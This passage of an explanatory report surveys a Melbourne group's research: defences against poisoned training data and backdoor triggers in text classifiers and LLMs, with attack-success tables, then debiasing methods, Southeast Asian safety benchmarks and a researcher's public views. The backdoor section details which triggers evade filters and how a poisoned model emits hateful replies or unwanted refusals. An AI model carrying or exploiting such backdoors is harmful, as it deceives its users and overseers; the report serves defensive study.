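Here *n* is the number of training examples with the word, *p* is the share of those examples with the label, and *p*₀ is the label's share in the whole dataset. Suppose a word appears in 100 sentences. If there are two equally common labels, *p*₀ is 0.5 and the denominator is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05. If 98 of the sentences have the same label, *z* is 0.48 / 0.05 = 9.6. If only 55 do, *z* is 1.0, which could easily be chance.

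The score also grows with the square root of *n*. A word with the same 98% share in 10,000 sentences would score 96. This helps expose triggers, which an attacker has to repeat, but it also raises the scores of common words that naturally favour one label. The researchers therefore removed only extreme outliers, whose *z* scores were at least 18 standard deviations from the average *z* of all words.

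The full filter does the same for grammatical patterns and then for words. The researchers tested it with one-fifth of the training data poisoned, on SST-2, OLID, AG News and QNLI. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. The table gives averages for three kinds of trigger: rare words, an inserted sentence and an unusual sentence structure.

| Dataset | Attack success before | After filtering | Model with no backdoor | Accuracy before → after |
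|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.6% | 14.0% | 9.6% | 92.1% → 92.2% |
| OLID | 99.9% | 43.1% | 43.4% | 84.0% → 84.3% |
| AG News | 99.8% | 33.6% | 1.8% | 94.4% → 94.2% |
| QNLI | 99.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 90.7% → 90.5% |

The OLID result is as good as could be expected, even though it looks poor, because a clean model makes the same mistakes just as often. On AG News, the average obscures a complete failure against unusual structures, where attack success was 99.5%, compared with 0.7% for both rare words and inserted sentences. The filter removed about 93% of the poison in the unusual-structures test, but the remainder, roughly 2% of the training data, was enough to keep the backdoor working.

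Accuracy hardly changed, although the filter discarded about a third of the training data on average, including many clean examples. The method needs few resources because it doesn't require a trained model or clean dataset. However, it can't repair a model that already had a backdoor before this round of training. It also did worse with a stronger network. On QNLI, attacks using unusual sentence structures succeeded 60.3% of the time against RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and 19.1% of the time against BERT.

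Few researchers have taken this approach. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) cites only three studies that treat poisoning as spurious correlation, and suggests that such methods could be valuable as triggers become more varied and harder to notice. The group's next paper gives some reason for doubt, because counting words failed almost completely against triggers made of synonyms, which spread the signal over many ordinary words.

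### SEEP

*SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness by tracking how a model learns each example. The method first trains a model on the poisoned data and, after every pass, records the probability *p* that the model gives to each example's label. It then averages 1 / (1 − *p*) over the passes. Backdoored models are extremely confident about poisoned examples, so this formula magnifies the difference between those examples and clean ones. A probability of 0.9 becomes 10, while 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000.

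The 1% of examples with the highest averages become "seeds". The program uses the trained model's internal representation of each example, a list of numbers, to find the five nearest neighbours of every seed and mark them as suspicious. It repeats this for the newly marked examples until the new ones no longer resemble the seeds. It then removes every marked example and trains a new model on the rest.

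Both steps are necessary. Against synonym triggers on SST-2, the full method reduced attack success to 29.4%, while removing the same number of examples by confidence alone left it at 95.6%. Choosing seeds with the formula instead of by plain probability also reduced the share of clean examples that the program wrongly marked on QNLI from 87.9% to 0.5%.

The three methods for classifiers used the same network and the same share of poison on SST-2, so their results are roughly comparable:

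| Trigger | No defence | IMBERT | Correlation filter | SEEP | Model with no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 60.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 18.9% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Unusual structure | 95.9% | 94.1% | 29.7% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Synonyms | 97.7% | Not tested | 96.6%* | 29.4% | 22.4% |

\* Apparently the version that counts only words.

SEEP was also the best of the group's methods against synonym-based attacks on the other datasets. It reduced attack success from 99.2% to 20.1% on AG News and from 99.2% to 15.6% on QNLI. On OLID, attack success was still 76.9%, well above the 49.6% for a clean model. Average accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on every dataset.

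The 20% poisoning rate in these tests is high, so He and colleagues also tried lower ones. With 1% of SST-2 poisoned, synonym triggers succeeded 83.9% of the time without a defence and 26.3% with SEEP. The method also worked for two small LLMs used as classifiers, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters. A rival defence called ABL did better in some tests, including synonym triggers on QNLI, where it cut the success rate to 0.2%, but it gave no protection on OLID. SEEP was more consistent, but it requires training a model twice.

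### Attacks that survive on LLMs

The group designed the correlation filter and SEEP for classifiers, not for LLMs that write free text. He and colleagues tested four defences from other groups against their multilingual attack. ONION removes words that make an input less fluent, and clean fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data. BEEAR adjusts the model to resist the internal changes that a backdoor causes, and CleanGen uses a second model to guide the output.

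The researchers applied them to BLOOM, an open multilingual LLM, after poisoning its Spanish and Indonesian training data. These are average success rates over 12 languages for two kinds of unwanted output:

| Defence | Hateful reply | Refusal in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 74.7% |
| ONION | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| BEEAR | 54.7% | 53.0% |
| CleanGen | 0% | 1.0% |

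CleanGen almost eliminated the attack, so the paper's closing statement that no existing approach "effectively counters" it is too strong. But CleanGen only works if the second model is trustworthy. When the researchers gave it a second model with a backdoor, the final output tended to show that model's bad behaviour. Developers who download both models from public collections may have no way to check either.

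Customers of commercial models have fewer options, because three of the four defences require access to the model's internals. The researchers could test only the fourth, ONION, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With ONION, the attack succeeded 89.3% of the time after poisoning in French and 82.9% after poisoning in Chinese, compared with more than 99% without it. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but the study found that the attack spread more easily between languages in more capable models.

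## Fairness research, safety tests for Southeast Asian languages, and public statements on AI

Classifiers can also learn harmful shortcuts that no attacker planted, including some based on who wrote the text. If most tweets in one dialect are happy and most in another are sad, a classifier can do well in training just by recognising the dialect. It will then tend to misclassify sad tweets in the first dialect and happy tweets in the second.

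Between 2018 and 2023, Cohn and his colleagues in Melbourne published about a dozen papers on debiasing, which means changing a model's data, training or output to reduce differences in how it treats groups of people.

### Equal opportunity

Most of these papers use equal opportunity, a standard that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed in 2016. A classifier meets it if it finds the same share of true cases in every group. Suppose a program screens job applications from 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women. If it selects 90 of the men and 72 of the women, the gap is 18 percentage points.

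The standard doesn't cover unqualified applicants, so the program could still wrongly accept far more of them from one group. A developer could also close the gap by making the program worse for men, so the Melbourne papers report accuracy alongside the gap. When there are several labels, they calculate a gap for each one and usually combine them with a quadratic mean, the square root of the average squared gap.

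Most of the experiments use two English datasets. Moji contains tweets labelled happy or sad, with African American or Standard American English as a stand-in for the writer's race. Researchers skew its training set so that 80% of the African American English tweets are happy and 80% of the others are sad, but keep the test set balanced. Bios contains about 257,000 training biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders.

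The balanced test set makes debiasing look easier on Moji than it might be elsewhere. Dialect doesn't help predict the mood of the test tweets, so a model that stops relying on it becomes fairer and more accurate. When the test data has the same skew as the training data, ignoring such a feature can reduce accuracy.

### Adversarial training

Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, trained two networks against each other. The main network turns a text into an internal representation and predicts the label from it. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out the author's gender, age or location from the same representation. The discriminator trains to get better at this, while the main network trains to minimise

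task error − λ × discriminator error

The minus sign rewards the main network for making the discriminator fail, and λ controls the size of that reward. In practice, the program calculates the adjustment that would help the discriminator and reverses its sign before applying it to the main network.

Yitong Li and his co-authors first tested the method on part-of-speech tagging, with 600 sentences from online reviews. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.3% for writers over 45 and from 89.9% to 92.0% for those under 35, which cut the gap from 1.5 points to 0.3. These are small differences on very little data. Average accuracy rose more, from 71.7% to 77.0%, on African American English lyrics, subtitles and tweets, which the tagger had not seen in training.

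In a second test, the main network predicted the star ratings of reviews. Without protection, the discriminator identified which of five countries the reviewer came from 53.4% of the time. When the network hid gender, age and country together, this fell to 28.1%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The quality of the predicted ratings hardly changed.

However, the test may overstate the privacy because the attacker was the same discriminator that the main network had been trained to defeat. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) made this criticism within months.

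Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, used three discriminators instead of one. Left alone, the three tend to learn the same clues, so Xudong Han and his co-authors added a penalty whenever their internal representations overlapped. They tested the method on Moji:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap, first label | Gap, second label | Dialect identified from representation |
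|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% |
| One discriminator | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% |
| Three, no penalty | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% |
| Three, with penalty | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% |

The penalty also made results more consistent between training runs. But the 8.4-point gap covers only one of the two labels, and the quadratic mean of both is 18.5. A simple attacker could still identify the dialect 84.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Han and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested gave meaningful privacy. This was partly because all the methods started from an existing network that already exposed the dialect, and left that network unchanged.

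### Balanced training

A simpler approach is to correct the imbalance in the training data. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, which appeared at EMNLP in 2022, gave each training example the weight

(examples with this label) / (number of groups × examples with this label in this group)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 surgeons, 800 men and 200 women. Each man gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 800) = 0.625 and each woman 1,000 / (2 × 200) = 2.5, so each group counts as 500 people. Down-sampling would instead discard 600 of the men at random.

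| Training on Bios | Examples | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Weights | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Down-sampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |

Down-sampling discarded about 86% of the data, but it did better than weighting on both measures and trained faster than the ordinary model. The paper's main results for balanced training therefore come from down-sampling, even though its formula describes weights.

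Han and his co-authors also built a "gated" model, which takes the author's group as an input and has a separate component for each group. On its own, it made bias much worse, with a gap of 65.2 points on Moji. Combined with balanced training, it reduced the gap to 13.8, compared with 21.5 for balanced training alone. But it requires each person's group whenever it is used, and an employer may not have that information or be allowed to use it.

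### Fair representations and fair predictions

Adversarial training rests on the assumption that a model that can't detect a person's group will treat the groups equally. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested this by comparing how well an attacker could recover the group with how large the gap in predictions was. They included a new "contrastive" method, which pulls together the representations of texts with the same label and mixes those of different groups. These are four of the eight methods they compared:

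| Method | Moji: group recovered | Moji: gap | Bios: group recovered | Bios: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| Three discriminators | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Contrastive | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Gated, with balanced training | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |

The gated model doesn't hide the group at all, yet its predictions are among the fairest. The contrastive model hides gender best on Bios but has a slightly larger gap than a model with no debiasing.

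The correlation between the two kinds of fairness was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bios. These figures are less precise than they look, because Aili Shen and her co-authors calculated them from thousands of simulated results based on five runs of each method. The individual counterexamples are stronger evidence. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) similarly concluded in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that stereotyped associations inside language models can be independent of how fairly the models perform.

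Adversarial training still reduced the gap on both datasets, so the 2018 idea holds up better than the reasoning behind it. Developers have to measure predictions directly to check for equal treatment, and test for privacy separately.

### Comparing methods

By 2022 there were many debiasing methods, and researchers had tuned and tested them differently. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) put 14 of them into *fairlib*, a free toolkit, and ran eight under the same conditions. Four did better than in their original papers, which the team attributed to better tuning and selection.

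The method with three discriminators had a combined gap of 18.5 points on Moji in *Balancing out Bias*, but 9.6 in the toolkit. Balanced training also did better in the toolkit, where it reached 83.8% accuracy on Bios instead of 79.4% and was the only method to improve both accuracy and fairness. Some of the advantage reported in *Balancing out Bias* therefore came from weak tuning of the rival methods, as Han and colleagues partly acknowledge in the paper's list of limitations.

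Even when debiasing methods are tuned equally, which one ranks best depends on the selection rule. Most have a setting, such as λ, that trades accuracy for fairness. Shen and colleagues compared an earlier contrastive method with INLP, which removes the parts of a representation that a simple classifier could use to identify the group. Fairness here is 100 minus the gap. On Bios, INLP was fairer among models with at least 70% accuracy (about 95 against 89), but the contrastive method was more accurate among models with a fairness of at least 96 (about 53% against 49%).

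One compromise is to measure a model's distance from a perfect model, with 100% accuracy and a fairness of 100. A smaller distance is better. The ordinary Moji model in the toolkit had 72.3% accuracy and a fairness of 61.2, so it fell short by 27.7 and 38.8, and its distance is √(27.7² + 38.8²) = 47.7.

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues proposed comparing whole methods instead of single models. Researchers vary a method's setting, plot the accuracy and fairness of each resulting model, and keep only the models that no other model beats on both measures. The area under the curve through these models is the method's score.

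The paper also examined how researchers combine many gaps into one number. Suppose one classifier has gaps of 2, 2 and 20 points on three professions, and another has gaps of 9 on all three. The first looks fairer by the ordinary average, 8 to 9. The second looks fairer by the quadratic mean, 9 to 11.7, because that measure gives more weight to large gaps. Using ratios instead of differences can also change the ranking. Rates of 90% and 72% differ by 18 points, as do rates of 20% and 2%, but in the second pair one group's rate is ten times the other's.

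None of these choices is right for every purpose. Han and his co-authors therefore asked researchers to report the make-up of the dataset, the measure, whether they used scores, differences or ratios, and how and why they combined the results. *Tangled up in BLEU* had similarly argued against relying on a single summary number.

Most of these methods need training data labelled with each person's group, which developers often don't have. Han, Baldwin and Cohn developed a version of adversarial training in 2021 that needs fewer of these labels, and a method in 2023 that trains a model without them.

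### Names in translation

Jun Wang, who led much of the research on poisoned translation data, also studied bias in translation. Wang, Benjamin Rubinstein and Cohn wrote *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation*, listed among Cohn's publications for 2022. Many languages mark gender where English does not. To translate "Sarah is a doctor" into German, for example, a system should use the name to choose the feminine *Ärztin* over the masculine *Arzt*.

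Wang and his co-authors found that leading systems were poor at this, particularly with women's names. Names could also affect how the systems translated words that can be either positive or negative. Adding training examples with names switched at random largely removed the problem without harming translation quality.

### Students, colleagues and funding

The Australian Research Council funded the project "Fairness in Natural Language Processing" from 2020 to 2022. According to Baldwin's online CV, it was worth 470,000 Australian dollars, and he led it jointly with Cohn and Lea Frermann, another Melbourne researcher. Shen and colleagues credit council grant DP200102519, which is probably the grant for this project. A different council grant supported the 2018 paper.

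The CV lists Yitong Li (2016–2020), Shivashankar Subramanian (2017–2020), Nitika Mathur and Ekaterina Vylomova as doctoral students whom Baldwin supervised with Cohn. Mathur and Vylomova worked on translation. Aili Shen's doctoral supervisors were Baldwin, Jianzhong Qi and Bahar Salehi, not Cohn, and by late 2022 she had moved to Amazon.

Xudong Han was the first author of most of the fairness papers. The papers list a student address at Melbourne for him but don't list his supervisors. Cohn was probably one of his supervisors, because the two had published together since 2019.

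Subramanian led two fairness papers in 2021, one of them on intersectional bias. A model with this bias may treat men and women equally overall, and speakers of two dialects equally overall, but do badly for women who speak one of the dialects. The number of such groups grows quickly, since five attributes with two values each produce 32 combinations.

### Safety tests for Southeast Asian languages

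Cohn has more recently studied a similar question about languages. Many AI services use a safeguard, a model that checks users' requests or an LLM's replies and flags harmful ones. If a safeguard catches 90% of harmful requests in English and 72% in Burmese, the gap between the languages is 18 percentage points, the same as the gap between men and women in the recruitment program.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) is a set of test examples for measuring such differences. It covers seven Southeast Asian languages and pairs each example with an English version, so that researchers can compare a safeguard's answers to the same content in both languages. Native speakers from the countries concerned wrote or checked all the examples, which fall into three sets: safety topics common around the world, "in-the-wild" examples, and requests to generate content about Southeast Asia.

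Most earlier multilingual tests were translated from English, so they miss local dangers. For instance, keluak, a seed used in Indonesian cooking, is poisonous unless prepared properly. A safeguard without this information can't recognise a dangerous keluak recipe, even if it processes Indonesian well.

*SEA-Guard* (2026) presents a safeguard for Southeast Asia, trained on culturally grounded data in Burmese, English, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Its developers argue that translating English training data doesn't work well, because machine translation is poor for many of these languages and the English data often leaves out local food, traditions, history and places. They found that even leading safeguards lacked the necessary cultural knowledge.

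Cohn co-authored both papers, which the University of Melbourne lists among his 2026 conference publications. He had already worked on the region's languages with Alham Fikri Aji. Their 2025 test suite, LoraxBench, covers 20 languages of Indonesia and six tasks, including translation and questions about culture. According to its abstract in the ACL Anthology, LLMs did visibly worse in the other languages than in Indonesian, and models built for the region had no clear advantage over general multilingual ones.

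### Public statements on AI

Cohn gave his views on AI in two undated Goethe-Institut pages. The article *Will machine translation ever be on par with humans?* mentions a data leak "in 2017" as a past event, so it probably dates from 2018 or later. In the other page, a profile, Cohn discusses 2030 and "the next decade" together, which suggests a date around 2020. The pages link to each other and probably appeared at about the same time.

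In the article, Cohn warned that neural translations could be fluent but wrong. He said a system might miss a nuance of the source "in order to make it good-sounding English", although it was not designed to do so. Newer systems such as Gemini still have this problem. In the OpenWHO tests, Gemini left out more than an older translation model did.

He also expected machine translation to help people learn languages and to become part of virtual assistants, so that users could talk to speakers of other languages or find foreign-language documents. Both forecasts were right, as LLM assistants now routinely translate, and the language app Duolingo added conversation practice with an LLM in 2023.

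In the profile, Cohn completed several unfinished sentences about AI. He said his "worst AI nightmare" was the hype cycle going "into overdrive, followed by a crash" when people realised that every technology has limits. He added that machine learning needs plenty of high-quality data, quoting the saying "garbage in, garbage out". No such crash had happened by December 2026, and AI had become far more capable and more widely used. His point about data has held up better, and his own research on poisoned training data supports it.

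Before he worked at DeepMind, Cohn's favourite project was the company's work on systems that learned to play Atari games and Go. He called it a "key stepping-stone" but thought there was still "a big jump" to problems such as understanding language. LLMs made much of that jump within a few years, mainly by learning to predict text. Developers now also train them with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in the game systems.

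He wanted an app by 2030 that could monitor brain activity and relate it to language and thought, but he was more sceptical about this and said he was "not holding [his] breath" for substantial progress in the next decade.

Asked what the future of AI needs, Cohn answered "a clear moral and ethical framework". He was concerned about systems that track people, make important decisions, repeat or worsen the biases in their data, or put privacy at risk. His 2018 paper with Li and Baldwin also dealt with bias and privacy. He didn't say whether the framework should consist of laws, professional rules or something else. Neither page includes his views on AI regulation, catastrophic risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).
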